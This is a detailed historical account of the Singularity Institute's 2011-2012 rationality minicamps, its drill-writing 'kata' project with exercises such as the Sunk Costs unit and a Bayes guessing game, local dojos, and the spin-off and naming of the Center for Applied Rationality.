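A participant who had flown in from Europe thought the camp taught too little about living among people who are not trying to be rational, since someone who loses a well-paid job by arguing with the boss on principle has gained nothing. The participant wanted the camp to end with a lecture on how to get things done from Professor Quirrell, the cynical teacher in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel.

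GuySrinivasan worried that a week among clever, likeable people had made him less critical of what they told him. He came "unsettlingly close" to accepting another participant's investment advice without looking for evidence against it. He had a similar reaction when people he had come to respect told him that meditation was very useful.

### What participants reported a year later

The same discussion contains about ten reports from people who had attended the camp some ten months earlier. These reports are better evidence than the exit survey because the attendees' excitement had time to fade and many of their claims are specific.

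Brandon Reinhart, who worked at the games company Valve, dressed better and felt more relaxed around strangers. He had practised the guitar for 415 hours, using Muehlhauser's advice on research and Critch's on learning to enjoy what one wants to do. At work he had helped introduce meetings where colleagues made predictions before launching new features. Another participant had sold a company and credited the systematic planning they had adopted after the camp. A third had stopped biting their nails and drinking soda, and could now ask women out. GuySrinivasan had gained many hours a week, mostly by playing fewer computer games and buying a car. He pointed out that nobody needed a minicamp for this, because a person can take a couple of hours to list how they spend the 168 hours in a week, look at the largest items, and cut each one back to the point where it stops being worth the time.

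Critch reported the biggest change. He had gone from about five hours of research a day to ten, changed his dissertation adviser, and won $24,000 of funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. He noted that his experience might not be typical because he had taught some of the sessions, and he was about to teach at the next camps too.

Jones, who posted as TheDave, was now giving weekly talks on material from the camp. He was willing to bet that if he had gone to some other inspirational retreat instead, it would have had no lasting effects on him. That is the right comparison for judging the camp's effect, but he had no way to test it.

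The broadest report came from a participant who had kept in touch with almost everyone through occasional video calls. This participant thought the camp had dramatically helped some people, noticeably helped nearly all, and noticeably harmed no one. One reader who had not attended but knew Elder said he had visibly improved, which matters because nearly all the other evidence is self-reported.

These accounts make it hard to believe that the camp did nothing. But anybody who had lost interest in LessWrong was unlikely to see the discussion, and people in their twenties often change jobs, habits and clothes in a year without going to a camp. Most of the reported improvements were also in social confidence, appearance, work habits and careers. Half of the timetable was about rationality, yet hardly anyone described correcting a belief or making more accurate judgements. One participant said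 that the rationality sessions had seemed right but had not led to better everyday decisions, while the social training had worked at once, and strangers now smiled at them in the street. The same participant doubted that a rationality organisation should specialise in social skills.

### Why the staff chose this format

In March 2012 the organisers said they were repeating the minicamp rather than the Boot Camp because they had tried both as experiments and the minicamp had worked better. According to Muehlhauser, the minicamp had also paid for itself, because participants later gave the Institute money that they probably would not have given otherwise.

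Readers asked why ten weeks of training would do less good than one. A Boot Camp participant suggested that the short camp could attract anyone able to take a week off, while the long one attracted mainly students and people with little else going on. The participant also said that living in close quarters had been fun for a week and then tiresome. An organiser added that some managers had performed worse than others, but did not want to discuss the details publicly.

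A commenter replied that these reasons might explain why people would enjoy the Boot Camp less, but not why they would learn less. If anything, younger people with fewer commitments should have gained more from the training, and they received much more of it. The commenter concluded that the organisers were judging the camps by how much people had liked them. The organisers had not measured reasoning at either camp, so they had no good answer. When another reader told them to test people before and after, one organiser replied that this was a difficult problem and asked for help. They could not simply give the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, at the start and end of a camp, because taking it once gives people practice for the second time.

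Still, one-week camps had practical advantages. Many more people could come, and the staff could revise the material between camps instead of once a summer. In response to the complaint about too much material and too little practice, the organisers promised that the next camps would have much less lecturing and much more time for exercises, which they had by then spent several months developing.

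## Rationality katas and dojos: building and testing drills, 2011 to 2012

The exercises that the organisers promised for the 2012 camps came out of the Singularity Institute's larger plan to set up a separate rationality organisation, which would make, among other things, "rationality katas" for local meetups, schools and colleges. In karate, a kata is a set sequence of movements that a student repeats until they come easily. A rationality kata would be a scripted session of exercises that drilled one reasoning skill. Anna Salamon later recalled that the staff hoped to reach hundreds of thousands of people this way, perhaps millions. They could not send a teacher to that many groups, so Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to write a script that somebody with little understanding of rationality could use to teach a meetup by reading it aloud.

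### From essays to practice

In January 2012 the staff advertised for one or two full-time employees, along with hourly workers and volunteers, to help write the katas. They asked readers to imagine learning baseball from essays about technique, which was much how LessWrong had been teaching rationality. The staff now wanted people to practice the skills with friends.

They also compared rationality to algebra. A class might spend a whole day on one rule, such as xᵃ × xᵇ = xᵃ⁺ᵇ, practising it until students can apply it while thinking about a larger problem. If people learned algebra only from essays, an ordinary student who worked through a standard textbook might outperform the best algebraists in the world. The staff wanted help writing the first such textbook for rationality.

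One reader replied that this had really happened, because Arabic mathematicians had overtaken the Greeks by inventing symbols that anyone could practise with. Another pointed out that the book that gave algebra its name used no symbols, and that the Greek mathematician Diophantus had used abbreviations centuries earlier.

A more serious weakness of the comparisons is that a batter sees where the ball goes and a pupil can check an answer at the back of the book, but someone who abandons a doctorate may never find out whether the decision was right. Anyone writing a kata therefore had to supply feedback as well as practice.

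Still, the staff had some reason to think that practice would help even people who knew the theory. Salamon estimated that she used many obviously useful habits, such as running small experiments, only about a tenth as often as she should. She and her colleagues also noticed that their thinking improved when they had to come up with twenty examples of the same error. Writing the exercises may be better training than doing them.

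### How the staff made a kata

Building a drill began with choosing an important skill and identifying what goes on in a person's mind when they use it. In an earlier essay, *The 5-Second Level*, Yudkowsky had described how to do this by breaking a skill into mental steps that each take a few seconds. For example, a man struggling to explain what "red" means can ask himself why he wanted to explain it, and remember that his friend has just driven through a red light. He needs an exercise that teaches the friend to tell red lights from green ones.

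In the first of the Center for Applied Rationality's *SotW* ("Skill of the Week") posts, Yudkowsky explained that the staff also looked for "pain points", real occasions when someone had gone wrong for lack of the skill. If nobody could think of many, the skill probably mattered less than it seemed to. The ones they did think of gave the designers concrete cases to work with.

Next they invented several exercises that would make people do the right kind of thinking, and wrote many instances of each. For sunk costs, they wrote about twenty very short stories, such as one about Lara, who is playing poker and has bet $200 in earlier rounds. Each story had to illustrate the intended error, not a similar one. Writing such examples turned out to be one of the main bottlenecks, and the people who were good at inventing exercises were not always good at it.

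The designers then added whatever background explanation people needed, and three things to do or watch for over the following week. They turned this into a 90-minute session with slides, diagrams, booklets and small cartoons. The cartoons were meant to make people like the characters while noticing how ridiculous they were. Finally, the staff tried the session on newcomers, made large changes, and tried it again. They aimed the first version at people who worked in Silicon Valley startups, not at LessWrong readers.

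Several readers thought the advertisement described one impossibly gifted employee. The staff rewrote it, with some of the text in bold, to explain that they would welcome anyone who could do even one of the steps.

### The Sunk Costs unit

"Sunk Costs" was the only kata the staff had finished by then, and they were still testing it. They posted the slides and booklets as a sample.

A sunk cost is something a person has already spent and cannot recover. People commit the sunk cost fallacy when they base a decision on not wanting to have wasted what they spent, rather than on the decision's future consequences. Yudkowsky thought they did this to avoid the pain of admitting that an investment had become a loss.

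One example in the slides was an iPhone app. Suppose a developer has spent $4,000 on an app that will earn $7,000 once it is finished. If finishing it will cost another $4,000, she should carry on, because she will pay $4,000 and receive $7,000. The project will lose $1,000 overall, but if she stops she will lose $4,000. If finishing it will cost $9,000, she should stop, because carrying on would add $2,000 to her losses. The right choice would be the same if she had already spent $400 or $40,000. She commits the fallacy if she pays the $9,000 because she doesn't want the first $4,000 to go to waste.

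A reader was puzzled by this example because the rule seemed to imply that she should always be willing to spend up to $6,999.99 more, however many times the costs had overrun. She was right to think that she should take her low original estimate into account. Past spending is no reason to continue, but it can be evidence about future costs. If she expected to spend $2,000 on the first stage and spent $4,000, her estimate of $4,000 for the rest may also be half the true figure, and she should stop if the rest would cost $8,000.

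The designers wanted people to learn to think of a sunk cost as a "purchased option". In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price. The developer's $4,000 has bought her the right to a $7,000 app for another $4,000, and she can now ask whether that is a good deal.

The staff later gave another example, about Paul, who is three years into a four-year PhD in Obscure Egyptian Poetry. On one line he writes what using his option would require, "One more year of work", and on another what he would get for it, "3% chance of getting a low-paying teaching position". The three years he has already spent appear on neither line. They matter only because they have reduced the work left on the degree from four years to one. This exercise is probably easier than trying to ignore those years, because it gives Paul a question to answer about them.

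In the session, the presenter alternated between explanations and timed exercises, in which people did as many problems as they could in three minutes. In one booklet, they marked whether each story contained a sunk cost and whether anyone in it was committing the sunk cost fallacy. On another sheet, they separated the story they disliked and the story they preferred from the facts they could not change. For example, someone may dislike the story that they bought a cupboard full of nasty peanut butter, and prefer the story that they cleverly bought good peanut butter in bulk. The facts are that they own a year's supply of a brand they have never tried, and that if it is nasty, eating it will not get their money back.

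People then formed pairs for the "transfer step". Each person looked for times they had made the mistake and for future occasions when they were likely to face it. Without this step, they might become very good at spotting errors in stories about Lara but never notice their own.

Readers who tried the booklets disputed some of the answers. In one story, Sandra has left her job in Los Angeles to live with her boyfriend in New York, and is starting to find him boring. According to the booklet, she was committing the fallacy, but a reader pointed out that she never gives the move as a reason to stay with him. In another, Ellery has slightly burnt her soup and would have to spend $12 to replace it. A different reader noted that the $12 is a future cost, so she is right to consider it. Both objections are sound and show how hard it was to write examples that illustrated exactly the intended point.

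Early reports on the unit were good. An organiser wrote that newcomers and LessWrong readers had seemed interested and had started to notice sunk costs in their own lives. But by the end of March, Yudkowsky was calling this sort of booklet exercise "silly" and describing the audience as unenthusiastic. He wondered whether the problems were too easy, or whether people disliked doing them alone. Both accounts could be right, since people can find an idea useful even if the worksheet bores them.

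### Should a test have come first?

The January advertisement led to an argument about whether to develop rationality tests or exercises first. A commenter reminded the staff that they had once thought a school needed the tests first, and asked what had changed their minds. The commenter also asked how they would avoid "epistemic viciousness", the bad habits that lead martial arts schools to believe in untested techniques.

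An organiser replied that the staff would like such measures. Several people from the summer camps had worked on them, and the organiser had been testing a daily checklist for estimating one's own habits and progress. But the organiser argued that writing exercises did not make the lack of measures worse, and mentioned once taking a dance class that helped, although nobody measured the improvement.

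The commenter answered that martial arts masters and psychotherapy gurus could say the same. Beginners trained to notice "post-colonial alienation or intelligent design" in their lives would also get better at noticing it. If so, the fact that people were finding sunk costs after taking the Sunk Costs unit proved little.

Another reader distinguished between whether training produces a skill and whether the skill is useful. A sunk cost has a clear definition, so it is possible to check whether someone has identified one correctly. It is much harder to find out whether people who can do this lead better lives.

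The staff could have tested the easier question at once by giving half of a group the Sunk Costs unit and the other half a different lesson, then asking everybody to mark twenty new stories. To answer the commenter, some of the stories would have had to look like the fallacy without being examples of it, so that people who saw sunk costs everywhere would lose points. The staff would also have needed to settle the disputes about Sandra and Ellery first.

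When an organiser asked how they should proceed, one reader suggested that the first full-time employee should begin by finding a measure of rationality that was better than human intuition. The staff kept writing exercises but soon offered prizes for good ways to verify that someone had acquired a skill. In December 2013, the Center for Applied Rationality reported that it had tried an existing measure, giving questions devised by the psychologist Keith Stanovich to people at a LessWrong meetup. They scored close to the maximum before any training, so the test could not show whether training improved them.

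### Saturday tests and a better exercise

The Center for Modern Rationality, as the project was called for part of 2012, needed people to practise on, so it invited anyone in the San Francisco Bay Area to take part in draft lessons on a Saturday.

At one of these sessions, in March 2012, Yudkowsky taught an 80-minute unit on Bayes' rule to people who had not read the Sequences. Most were programmers or had other technical jobs, so he could cover the math quickly. Afterwards he worried that they had not learned to apply the rule. He wished he had a pamphlet of practice problems to hand out; even three problems would have let him check.

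The following Wednesday he attended a class that Andrew Critch was teaching to mathematics students at Berkeley. Critch turned his back while a helper touched an object to his neck and told him it was either a cellphone or a pen. From the feel of it, Critch gave odds of 60 to 40 that it was a phone. The helper then asked how likely each object was to be red, green or blue. Critch thought a phone was more likely to be one of those colours, though he did not give exact figures. When he heard that the object was one of them, he changed his odds to 75 to 25. He then turned round and saw a metallic blue phone.

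Critch's new odds were right if phones are twice as likely as pens to be red, green or blue. Under Bayes' rule, he should multiply his original odds of 60:40 by this 2:1 ratio, which gives 120:40, or 75:25. If phones and pens were equally likely to be one of those colours, the colour would not have been evidence either way, and he should have stayed at 60:40.

The students then played the game in pairs. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody working on the Bayes unit had thought of anything like it, though it seemed embarrassingly obvious in retrospect. The game was physical and social, and players learned immediately what the object was. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *CFAR Exercise Prize*, the staff adopted it for a minicamp, where several participants called it a key moment in understanding the rule. A single round gives weak feedback on someone's odds, because a person who says 75 to 25 should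 be wrong a quarter of the time.

CFAR kept testing lessons on volunteers for years. In March 2014, for example, it held a free evening session at its office a few days before a workshop, as *Meetup : Berkeley* (2014) announced. By the end of 2013 the staff had designed and tested over 100 classes. They estimated that designing, testing and redesigning a unit they "regarded as decent" now took about eight hours, down from about 40. Because the staff judged the units themselves, the estimate measures how much faster they met their own standard.

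### The exercise prize

Critch's game persuaded Yudkowsky that other people might think of exercises that the staff would miss. On 29 March 2012, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, he asked LessWrong's readers for suggestions. The center would pay $50 for each one it decided to test and another $500 for each one it adopted. Activities for local meetups were also eligible.

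Suggestions had to be concrete exercises, because the staff already had plenty of goals and needed ways to achieve them. "Figure out a way to get people to think consequentialistically about sunk costs" would not qualify. Paul's two lines about his PhD would qualify in principle, but audiences had been so bored by writing on paper by themselves that the staff would probably not test the exercise if they had any activity for two people. If another reader turned it into a game for pairs, the two readers would split the money.

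The staff did not say in advance what would count as success, beyond "Looks good enough to try" and "We decide to keep it". This was a missed opportunity, because the prize brought in competing exercises that the staff could have compared in an experiment.

One reader objected that cash rewards make people less creative, citing research popularised by the writer Dan Pink. Another replied that the research was about people who were already working on a task, not about persuading them to start. An organiser answered, "Not offering money wasn't working".

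#### Check Consequentialism

The first skill was to ask what good future events an action will cause. Yudkowsky called it "Check Consequentialism", after the view in ethics that people should choose actions by their probable results. He hoped it would help with several errors. A student who is staying in a PhD programme only because of the years already spent on it should be unable to think of any benefits of two more. A woman who won't raise a problem with her boyfriend because he "should know it already" might ask what will happen if she says nothing.

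People can answer almost any question about benefits with the excuse they already had. The student might say that a good result of continuing is that the earlier years won't have been wasted. Yudkowsky suggested also asking when the result happens and how long it lasts. A higher salary starts on a certain date and continues for years, but "not having wasted my time" doesn't happen at any particular time.

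People who are good at arguing can get round this too by claiming that abandoning a sunk cost is itself a bad consequence, as one person did in a trial of the unit. The claim is legitimate only if they describe the consequence properly. For instance, someone who expects to feel sick for three days after leaving the PhD can weigh that against all the work still to do.

One reader proposed a game to teach this. A volunteer judge leaves the room, and the leader describes several situations to everyone else. In one, you have driven 45 minutes to a new restaurant and don't like the look of it. You can wait 25 minutes for a meal that you have an 80 per cent chance of not enjoying, or drive home and have decent leftovers. Everyone writes down a choice. The judge then comes back, hears only about the future, and chooses between a probably disappointing meal in 25 minutes and a decent one in 50. Players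 score a point whenever they match the judge's choice.

This is clever because the judge has never heard of the long drive and so cannot be influenced by it. But other readers soon pointed out that the restaurant meal costs money and the leftovers don't, and that eating at the restaurant would show whether it was worth coming back. They suggested setting the story on the last night before the end of the world, or on holiday in another city. Another problem is that a player who is fussier about food than the judge will lose points without having made any mistake.

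#### Be Specific

In April the Center for Applied Rationality's second *SotW* post asked for ways to teach people to be specific. Yudkowsky had watched the investors Paul Graham and Harj Taggar question startup founders on stage. One pair building a dating service said their software was "providing the better connections for people", which would have been equally true of Facebook or a telegraph company. Another founder could not explain how his product differed from its rival MixPanel. When asked for an example, he replied that his company already had revenue. Near the end it emerged that his product let customers measure, for example, only the page views of shoppers who had spent more than $200, which MixPanel supposedly did not.

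According to Yudkowsky, the investors wanted enough detail to judge for themselves whether the product was better, but the founder kept giving them reasons to take his word for it. He proposed using this distinction as a rough test of whether a statement is specific enough.

He also used the example of choosing days for tennis to show how much a vague description leaves open. If a day can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, hot or cool, and on a weekday or a weekend, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of day. "Sunny" fits four of them and "sunny and cool" fits two. Each kind can be good or bad for tennis, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible rules about when to play. A person who says only that some days are good for tennis has ruled out almost none of these rules.

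Salamon had tried and failed to teach this skill at an earlier camp by naming a category and asking people for examples. Participants did learn to be specific there, but from instructors who kept asking them to be. Yudkowsky concluded that a teacher could pass the skill on to an apprentice, but that nobody yet had exercises for it. This was a serious problem because people were supposed to use the kata without a teacher.

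Patheos' *LessWrong's cutting checks for epistemology drills* (2013) describes the Monday/Tuesday game, which its blogger had suggested. The player imagines that a claim is true on Monday and false on Tuesday, then describes each day, starting with "I wake up". The founder of the dating service would have to say what a lonely customer does on Monday evening that he can't do on Tuesday. If the two days are the same, the claim probably doesn't mean much. In the blogger's sabotage game, the player is right about something but has a resourceful enemy who wants to make them look foolish. The player has to say what evidence the enemy would forge or destroy, and the answer shows which facts their belief depends on. Another reader suggested orienteering in pairs, with one person navigating and the other running, so that vague directions would get them lost.

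A third *SotW* post was about avoiding motivated cognition, which means reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants. A reader suggested that pairs discuss a controversial subject and begin every sentence with a disclaimer about what might be biasing them. The staff had been working on exercises for avoiding it since at least January.

The LessWrong Wiki records that the staff adopted some of the suggestions they tested. They also paid $50 for several small improvements and for promising ideas that didn't quite work. The old requests stayed open, though the staff didn't check them often.

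### Dojos

A kata needed a group to practise it. One LessWrong reader planned to copy the martial arts school's regular meetings, local membership, open training sessions, and grades earned by passing tests. Another reader was sceptical because even ordinary dojos don't reliably teach people to fight.

Before the staff wrote any katas, at least one group had tried to start a rationality dojo. Some friends in Portland, Oregon, spent an evening on it in 2010 or 2011, and one of them wrote in the discussion *Rationality Dojo* that they "came up with exactly 4 exercises that we could readily practice". Katas were supposed to solve this shortage of exercises, but in November 2011 a LessWrong user was still asking for examples. A fan of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel thought that beginners would do better to study probability and critical thinking than to write fan fiction.

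The better-documented dojos came later, and most drew on CFAR's workshops. In October 2014 CFAR announced that it was running a weekly dojo for people who had attended a four-day workshop. Michael Smith, who was in charge of the curriculum, presented new techniques there each week. The Melbourne group, several of whose members had attended CFAR's first Australian workshops early that year, held a dojo on the first Saturday of most months. The LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong Melbourne* lists topics including memory, communication and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things will take.

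By about 2019 a group in Berlin had been meeting every Monday evening for over a year. Members meditated for ten minutes, checked whether they had kept the previous week's commitments, held three 25-minute sessions, and made new commitments. In some sessions they practised CFAR's techniques, and in others they worked on one person's problem. Instead of relying on a full-time teacher, the members took turns hosting. Each host had to bring at least one session, so nobody had much to prepare.

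These groups practiced regularly, as martial arts schools do, but none seems to have had grades or tests of skill, which would have shown whether anyone was improving.

### What became of the katas

The staff never produced the library of katas they had imagined for clubs and schools. According to Salamon, by the first 2012 minicamp they had mostly decided to teach people who were unusually easy to teach because they were willing to pay, travel and practise. She preferred this partly because CFAR would then answer to the people it was teaching. She also thought the staff knew how to run good minicamps, and she had few good ideas for improving the general public's reasoning.

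The exercises had also moved away from the original plan. A stranger can read a script aloud and hand out booklets, but the booklets had bored people. The alternative in "Be Specific" was an instructor who notices each time a student is vague, which is hard to script.

In December 2013 the Center for Applied Rationality was still telling donors that it wanted to create a free or cheap curriculum to reach far more people, and that it would try some activities for meetups if it could raise the money. By then some of its workshop alumni were teaching the techniques on their own, including at a self-improvement group in New York and a shelter for homeless young people in Oregon.

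## Separating rationality training from AI research

In the summer of 2011, the Singularity Institute decided to hand its rationality training to a new charity, which became the Center for Applied Rationality. The staff wrote their katas for the charity before it existed. By December 2012 the Institute was describing the Center as separate, but for most of the time in between, the Institute's own staff did much of the Center's work.

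### The plan of August 2011

The Singularity Institute published its strategic plan on 26 August 2011, soon after the Boot Camp ended. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm did much of the work on it. The Institute saw an opportunity to "spin off rationality training to another organization" so that it could concentrate on Friendly AI research. The corresponding goal was to encourage a new organisation to start teaching in the style of that summer's two camps. This goal came first in a list of ways to make the Institute run better, ahead of publishing its tax forms and adopting a conflict-of-interest policy. The plan did not include a timetable or name the new organisation.

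The Institute was giving up rationality training but wanted to keep its audience in the rationality community, which it called a critical source of money and talent. It planned to keep recruiting supporters through LessWrong and writing material for the site's meetups. It also wanted more critical thinkers in the wider world, "for use in recruiting, project implementation, and fundraising". Eliezer Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality and then go back to Friendly AI.

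Muehlhauser became executive director in November and began publishing monthly progress reports because supporters kept telling him they had no idea what the Institute was doing. The first was *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), whose text now uses the Institute's later name. It gave the "branding confusion" of working on both AI risk and rationality education as another reason for the separation. The staff expected the new organisation to launch in late 2012 or early 2013 and to bring significant funding to existential risk work.

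LessWrong readers had already discussed this confusion in August, in the comments on *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011). One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky was writing books about rationality and that some of the Institute's most visible programmes taught it, so a newcomer could easily mistake the Institute's purpose. The commenter thought this was bad for both causes. Donors to an AI charity expect it to fund AI work, and many atheists and skeptics who might welcome rationality training would think less of it because of its connection to the singularity, which they regarded as a fringe belief. The commenter was in a similar position, liking the rationality material but thinking a sudden leap in AI unlikely.

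Another reader was more worried that if the training went very well, there might one day be a self-supporting programme in every major city, and a small AI charity that tried to run them all would have little attention left for anything else. A staff member referred other readers to this comment.

A skeptic who would have avoided a course run by an AI charity might sign up for the same course from an organisation with a neutral name, without knowing that its founders still hoped the course would help with AI risk. A new name would make clear which organisation did what, but the founders would still need to tell participants about that hope.

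### Why keep the Summit?

Under the plan, the Institute would keep the Singularity Summit, its annual conference. One reader asked why, since the reason for giving up rationality training, to focus on Friendly AI, seemed to apply to a conference too. The reader's "slightly-bad faith" guess was that some people inside the Institute opposed the training and nobody opposed the Summit.

A staff member replied that the Institute might spin off the Summit at some point, but that spinning off the training had higher priority and people inside generally agreed about it. This addressed the guess about internal opposition but didn't explain why the Summit and the training were treated differently. The reader then clarified that the complaint was about the document, which should have explained how the Summit fitted the narrower mission when the training did not.

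Other parts of the plan contained most of the explanation. The Summit drew about 1,000 people, introduced them to the Institute's ideas about AI, and was starting to make a profit. The two camps had charged no fees and had spent most of their time on subjects other than AI. A year later, a reader suggested leaving the Summit with the old Institute and moving the AI work to a new one. Another reader replied that the Summit brought in a lot of the revenue.

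### Choosing a name

Inside the Institute, the project was called "Rationality Org". In January 2012, the staff asked LessWrong for a better name in *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!*, where they admitted that they had no ideas good enough to test on an audience, or even to mention.

Readers suggested well over a hundred names, including the Better Decisions Foundation, Decision Tree, Level Up, the Institute for Advanced Sanity and the Primate Debugging Group. One reader consulted articles on naming businesses and wrote a long list of requirements, including that the name should be short and easy to spell, and should not sound medieval or have criminal overtones.

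A popular early choice was "Waterline", after Yudkowsky's sanity waterline. Its supporters thought an obscure name would do no harm, since Oxfam and Google had done well enough with theirs. But it reminded other readers of Landmark, a company that sells self-improvement seminars, of the Sea Org, a religious order within Scientology, and of Bond villains who want to flood the planet. These were bad associations for a group about to invite strangers to live together and change how they thought. Most people would need "Bayesian" explained to them, and "sanity" suggested mental illness.

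One commenter complained that people were judging the names as insiders, and sorted the names of think tanks, seminar companies and social clubs by pattern. The most common pattern across all of them was clearly a plain description of the activity with a word such as "institute" or "center".

The name "Center for Applied Rationality" appeared in the comments with little fanfare, near "The Modern Rationality Institute". One reader thought "rationality" would make people imagine a cold logician like Mr Spock. Another thought "center" was wrong for an organisation that would probably not be based in a single building, and a third said the name might be too long. The staff used "Rationality Group" and "Center for Modern Rationality" for a while before settling on "Center for Applied Rationality". In June the Institute credited the name to the LessWrong user beoShaffer. The *Timeline of Center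 for Applied Rationality* dates the public announcement to 8 May 2012, three days before the first minicamp of that year.

### The Feynman Foundation

CFAR's articles of incorporation are dated 18 July 2011, about halfway through the Boot Camp, and give its name as the Feynman Foundation, presumably after the physicist Richard Feynman. It changed its name to Center for Applied Rationality on 10 July 2012. This is why its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2013 gives 2011 as the year of formation, while its website gives 2012 as the year it was founded.

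The Feynman Foundation was little more than a shell. Its 2012 tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Center for Applied Rationality*, shows that it had $250 at the start of that year and spent $3,219 during it. The president was William Ryan, the treasurer was Michael Keenan, and the secretary was Divia Melwani, one of the advertised instructors at the first minicamp. All three reported working zero hours a week and receiving no pay. The staff ran three minicamps and developed dozens of exercises that year. The Foundation's spending cannot have covered all that, so the Institute probably paid most of the cost.

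The date CFAR became a tax-exempt charity is harder to establish. The timeline lists 26 July 2011 as the date the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, approved this status, but Muehlhauser wrote at the end of July 2012 that approval had come "recently".

Muehlhauser was almost certainly right. The timeline dates both the approval of the articles and the approval of the tax exemption to 26 July 2011. If both dates were correct, the IRS would have approved the charity on the day it legally came into existence. A directory entry titled *Center for Applied Rationality*, which presents IRS data, dates the exemption ruling to June 2012.

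The earlier date probably comes from the approval letter, because these letters contain two dates. For example, the IRS (2010) wrote to the Litquake Foundation, a San Francisco charity, on 15 June 2010 to say that it was exempt from tax, effective 30 September 2009. The IRS normally backdates an exemption to the day of incorporation if the charity applies within 27 months. For CFAR, the effective date would then be 26 July 2011, about eleven months before the decision. So CFAR was probably not yet a recognised charity when the Institute published its plan. It was a corporation with another name, and even five months later it had only $250.

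The official descriptions of CFAR's work do not mention AI. The 2012 tax return lists its purpose as research on "human cognitive science", and the IRS classifies CFAR under medical research. The 2013 return describes reviewing the psychological literature, developing tools for clear thinking, and teaching them to people who show promise of using them for "philanthropic ends". That phrase is the closest the form comes to mentioning the founders' interest in existential risk.

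### Who founded it

CFAR's *Mission* names Salamon, Galef, Smith and Critch as the founders. The 2012 tax return lists none of them as an officer. According to ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality*, the 2013 return lists Salamon as president and executive director, Galef also as president, and Smith as chief financial officer.

Salamon did the most to turn the camps into an organisation. According to a 2016 *New York Times* article quoted in the timeline, Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. Salamon, who had worked at the Institute since 2008, volunteered in 2011 to work out what to do about that. She taught at the camps that summer, planned the new organisation in the autumn and tested lessons for it through the winter.

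Galef spoke for CFAR in public. In a talk at the Summit in October 2012, she explained why the center was training people's reasoning. She described the aim as getting human brains to serve people's own interests in the modern world instead of those of "ancient replicators", meaning genes. Smith handled both the finances and the curriculum, and signed the 2013 return. Critch, who was still finishing his doctorate, taught and contributed exercises such as the Bayes game. He is not listed as an officer for 2012 or 2013.

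Two other people have a good claim to be on the list. MIRI attributed the December 2011 plans for Rationality Org to "Anna and Eliezer, with some help from Luke". Yudkowsky also wrote the essays that inspired the idea and much of the early teaching material. His part in the planning that winter is better documented than Galef's, Smith's or Critch's. The timeline includes his name in a note of "co-founders/early people" still to be added.

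Muehlhauser taught at the camps, helped with the plans, and oversaw the separation as the Institute's director. He wrote that it had been a joy to set CFAR up "properly from the very beginning", with the right tools and processes, after the trouble of repairing the Institute. Neither he nor Yudkowsky counts as a founder, most likely because both stayed at the Institute. The separation was meant to let the Institute concentrate on Friendly AI, and Yudkowsky was its best-known researcher on the subject.

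### Was it always the plan?

In 2019 somebody asked CFAR's staff whether the founders had intended a separate organisation from the beginning, or had decided on one only after finding that the workshops didn't suit the Institute. A staff member who had joined in early 2012 said the plan by then was already to gather a group of people, rely on the Institute for support at first, and become independent some months later. Another person had the impression that the matter was more open during the 2011 Boot Camp, partly because nobody knew yet whether the camp would be worth repeating.

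These recollections describe different times, and both could be accurate. When Jasen Murray announced the Boot Camp in March 2011, he did not mention a new organisation. By late August the Institute had published a plan to create one. The decision therefore probably came that summer, between the end of the one-week minicamp and the plan's publication.

The articles of July 2011 might narrow this down further. If somebody set up the Feynman Foundation to take over the training, the decision was more than five weeks old when the Institute announced it. But the name has no obvious connection with the camps, and the stated purpose, research on cognitive science, would suit several kinds of project. The corporation may have begun as something else, and the staff may have taken it over later to save paperwork. The strategic plan is therefore the earliest firm evidence.

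### What the launch cost the Institute

At the end of July 2012, almost a year after the plan, Muehlhauser reviewed its goals one by one and recorded which the Institute had met. He thought launching CFAR was "perhaps the single most impressive thing we did this year", because dozens of smaller pieces had to work together. He also thought the Institute was somewhat behind where he had hoped it would be, largely because it had "poured so much" into the launch. In return, CFAR had started out in better shape than he expected.

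He didn't estimate this in hours or money, and he mostly gave other explanations when commenting on individual goals. The Institute had done little to estimate the level of risk from AI, and he said he would have liked the money to hire a researcher for it. It had stopped producing videos and articles for other websites because they achieved too little for their cost. Yudkowsky's rationality books were on hold until an established science writer could take them over. One donor had failed to pay a $46,000 pledge despite repeated reminders.

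Research had not stopped either. The Institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined, and it had taken on nearly a dozen remote researchers. CFAR must have taken time mainly from the few senior people who worked on both projects. For example, Yudkowsky was supposed to start publishing a series on open problems in Friendly AI in late August, but in late September a reader was still asking whether it was coming. Teaching rationality had taken up a good deal of his year, though there may have been other reasons for the delay.

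Donors were growing impatient, and Muehlhauser wrote that they understandably wanted the Institute to move from building a movement to doing research. He wrote that he had been fighting for this since he became director, and that creating CFAR was a large part of the solution. Setting up CFAR required the Institute to spend more time on rationality training in the short run so that it could later stop doing that work.

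Some readers were delighted. One called the separation a happy ending to a phase of the Institute's history, because the Institute had launched CFAR and was still recognisably devoted to Friendly AI. But the finances were not yet separate. During the Institute's fundraising drive that July, supporters could earmark donations for CFAR, and the matching money would also go to CFAR.

### The Institute changes too

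Separating the training did not solve all of the Institute's image problems, because its name also confused people. In June 2012 the Institute asked for help again, in *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*. A potential supporter had sent a summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher saw the word "singularity" and replied by criticizing Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who argues in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that technological progress keeps accelerating. The summary did not mention accelerating progress. The Institute was worried about an intelligence explosion, which could happen whether or not Kurzweil was right.

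The post suggested the names Center for AI Safety and I. J. Good Institute, the latter after the statistician who had written about an intelligence explosion in 1965. One reader knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the Singularity Institute because of its name. Another doubted that a better name would have helped, since such a person might find the Institute's arguments even more far-fetched than the word "singularity". A third warned against giving up a brand that attracted clever people who enjoyed strange ideas. Other proposals matched CFAR's name, such as the Center for Friendly Artificial Intelligence Research, or CFAIR. Several people objected that outsiders would take "friendly" to mean sociable robots.

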